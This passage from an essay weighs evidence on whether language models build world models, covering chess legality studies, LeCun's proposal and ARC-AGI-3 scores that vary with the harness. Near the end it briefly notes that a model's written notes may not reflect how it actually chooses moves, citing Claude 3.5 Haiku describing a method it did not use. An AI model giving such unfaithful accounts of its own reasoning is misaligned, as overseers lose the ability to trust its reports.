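If errors were independent, a model with GPT-4's rate of illegal attempts would get through 40 moves without one in fewer than one game in 200, while a model with GPT-6 Astra's rate would in about 82% of games. Memorised games can't explain this, since play soon reaches positions that don't appear in them. The 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also did well without any reasoning, almost two years before Marcus wrote, so training on text didn't inevitably lead to frequent illegal moves. Marcus knew of only one solid case of a network learning a representation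 of the board, in Othello, but Karvonen had already found and edited one in a small chess network.

The website makes the task easier, though, by giving the model the current position before each move, so its scores show that models can apply the rules to a new position, but not that they can keep track of one. *ChessArena* (2025) made models play without seeing the board and asked them to reconstruct it. DeepSeek-R1 got the whole board right 5% of the time, and another reasoning model 1%. GPT models also often broke the rules when reasoning was at its lowest setting. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), at least 70% of the moves they made in unfamiliar positions at that setting were illegal.

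Recognising impossible positions is another test of whether a model knows the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 such positions, with instructions to check each one and refuse to evaluate it if it was illegal. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them.

GPT-5 improves with reasoning, and a reasoning model can write down where the pieces are and check each candidate move against that list. If it does, part of its record of the board is in its text rather than its activations. Marcus's definition does not specify whether such a record counts as "internal". The answer depends on whether we mean internal to the network or to the whole system, which includes the text it writes and reads.

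### The case for a separate world model

Some researchers would rather build a world model into the system. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes a system with a separate module that predicts the results of possible actions, so that the system can compare them before it acts. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They grant that language models represent some facts about objects and places, but point out that next-token training does not force these representations to stay consistent as the world changes.

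They also argue that errors accumulate over a long series of steps. This matters less when the environment responds to each action, because the response may reveal a mistake that the system can then correct. Alaswad and colleagues count such correction as an advantage of world models, but a language model that reads the response can also correct itself.

In one experiment, agents with direct access to the state of a new game called FLUX won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for language models that played from text. Only the agents had trained on the game, so the gap reflects both their practice and their access to the state.

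Giving a language model a world model may not be enough to make it plan well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could try out an action in a simulator before taking it. Many agents seldom used the simulator even when it would have helped, and larger or more capable models used it less. Agents that did use it often considered only one possible future, or overrode the simulation with their own reasoning. So an agent can plan badly even when it has a usable world model, as Richens and colleagues allowed. The result also counts against assuming that a system with a world model will use it to look ahead.

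### Games without instructions

If language models cannot track a changing world, they should do badly in games whose rules they have to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 such games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win.

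In a hypothetical game, one key might move a small block, and touching a striped tile might rotate a second shape. The level might end when the second shape matches a third one in the corner. The player is told neither the rules nor the goal, so they have to find the first two rules by experiment, guess the goal, and then work out a route that touches the tile the right number of times. Later levels add more rules.

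The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept 110 of the environments private. To check that two environments were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They accepted an environment only if at least two of ten people solved it completely on their first attempt, and they base their statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments on this test. The average person does much worse. OpenAI later estimated that the human testers averaged 48% on the public environments.

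The score for each level is the square of a ratio, the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, so a system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and testers stop a system after about five times as many actions as a human takes. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that a system solved 30% of the environments.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after a rescoring in April. Leading models were already doing well on the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, so this looked like the collapse that Dennett's charge predicts. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% for the same model under different conditions. Both were the highest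 scores yet.

### Two scores for one model

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each new grid and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

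In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Many people mixed two tests when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when it keeps its train of thought. The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra often lost track of what it had learned when it had only its notes. A low score under the standard conditions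 could thus reflect poor memory between moves rather than an inability to work out rules.

A harness can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one environment by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built using their knowledge of some public environments. It scored 0% on another environment with or without that harness. The strategy that solved the first environment evidently came from the researchers who built the harness.

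### Learned rules or a larger prepared region

The simplest explanation for the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is that newer models are better at working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This supports the explanation, because blind trial and error would have taken far more actions.

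Astra's notes are more direct evidence. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Other notes describe how the parts of a game interact and list the changes needed to finish a level. In a separate setup that let Astra run code, it wrote programs that simulated a maze, its guards and their patrols, and another program that checked the predictions against what happened. Those programs contain a state record and a transition model that anyone can read. They support LeCun's view that an explicit world model is useful for planning, although a language model built this one.

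The other explanation is that developers have prepared their models for a much larger set of cases. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Those tests present coloured grids as numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. Developers can have a model generate and attempt new puzzles of the same type, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, even a private test may contain little that is new to the model. Developers could do the same with games, using the 25 public environments of ARC-AGI-3.

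Preparation of this kind could teach a model which rules are common in such games, but not the layout of a private level or which rules apply there. The model would still have to work those out and keep track of changes as it played. Similarly, Dennett's Great Falls could fool one visitor with a rented Rembrandt, but it would need real museums to be prepared for every possible visitor. So if developers did prepare Astra for ARC-AGI-3, that would cast doubt on how far its ability extends beyond such games, but much less on whether it models the games it solves.

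There is still serious doubt about how broad this competence is. The environments are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's score makes it a general intelligence. The theorem on general agents would let us infer more, but it applies only to agents that are competent at a much wider range of goals than anyone has tested here. Other games provide some evidence of broader competence. GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended, although people had written about the original game for years.

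### What outsiders cannot check

Only OpenAI knows whether it trained Astra on games like these. ARC Prize can keep its environments private and refuse to report results from systems built specially for them, but it cannot inspect the training data. ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might still use tools behind the developer's interface. The provider adapter adds to the uncertainty because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

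Outsiders also cannot probe or edit Astra's activations as researchers did with the Othello network, but they could edit its notes. An experimenter could change "facing west" to "facing east" between two moves and remove any other record of the direction. If Astra then turned as a player facing east should, that would show that its moves depend on the written record. ARC Prize's analysis describes the notes but reports no experiment of this kind, so some of the notes may merely describe the game while other processes choose the moves, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.
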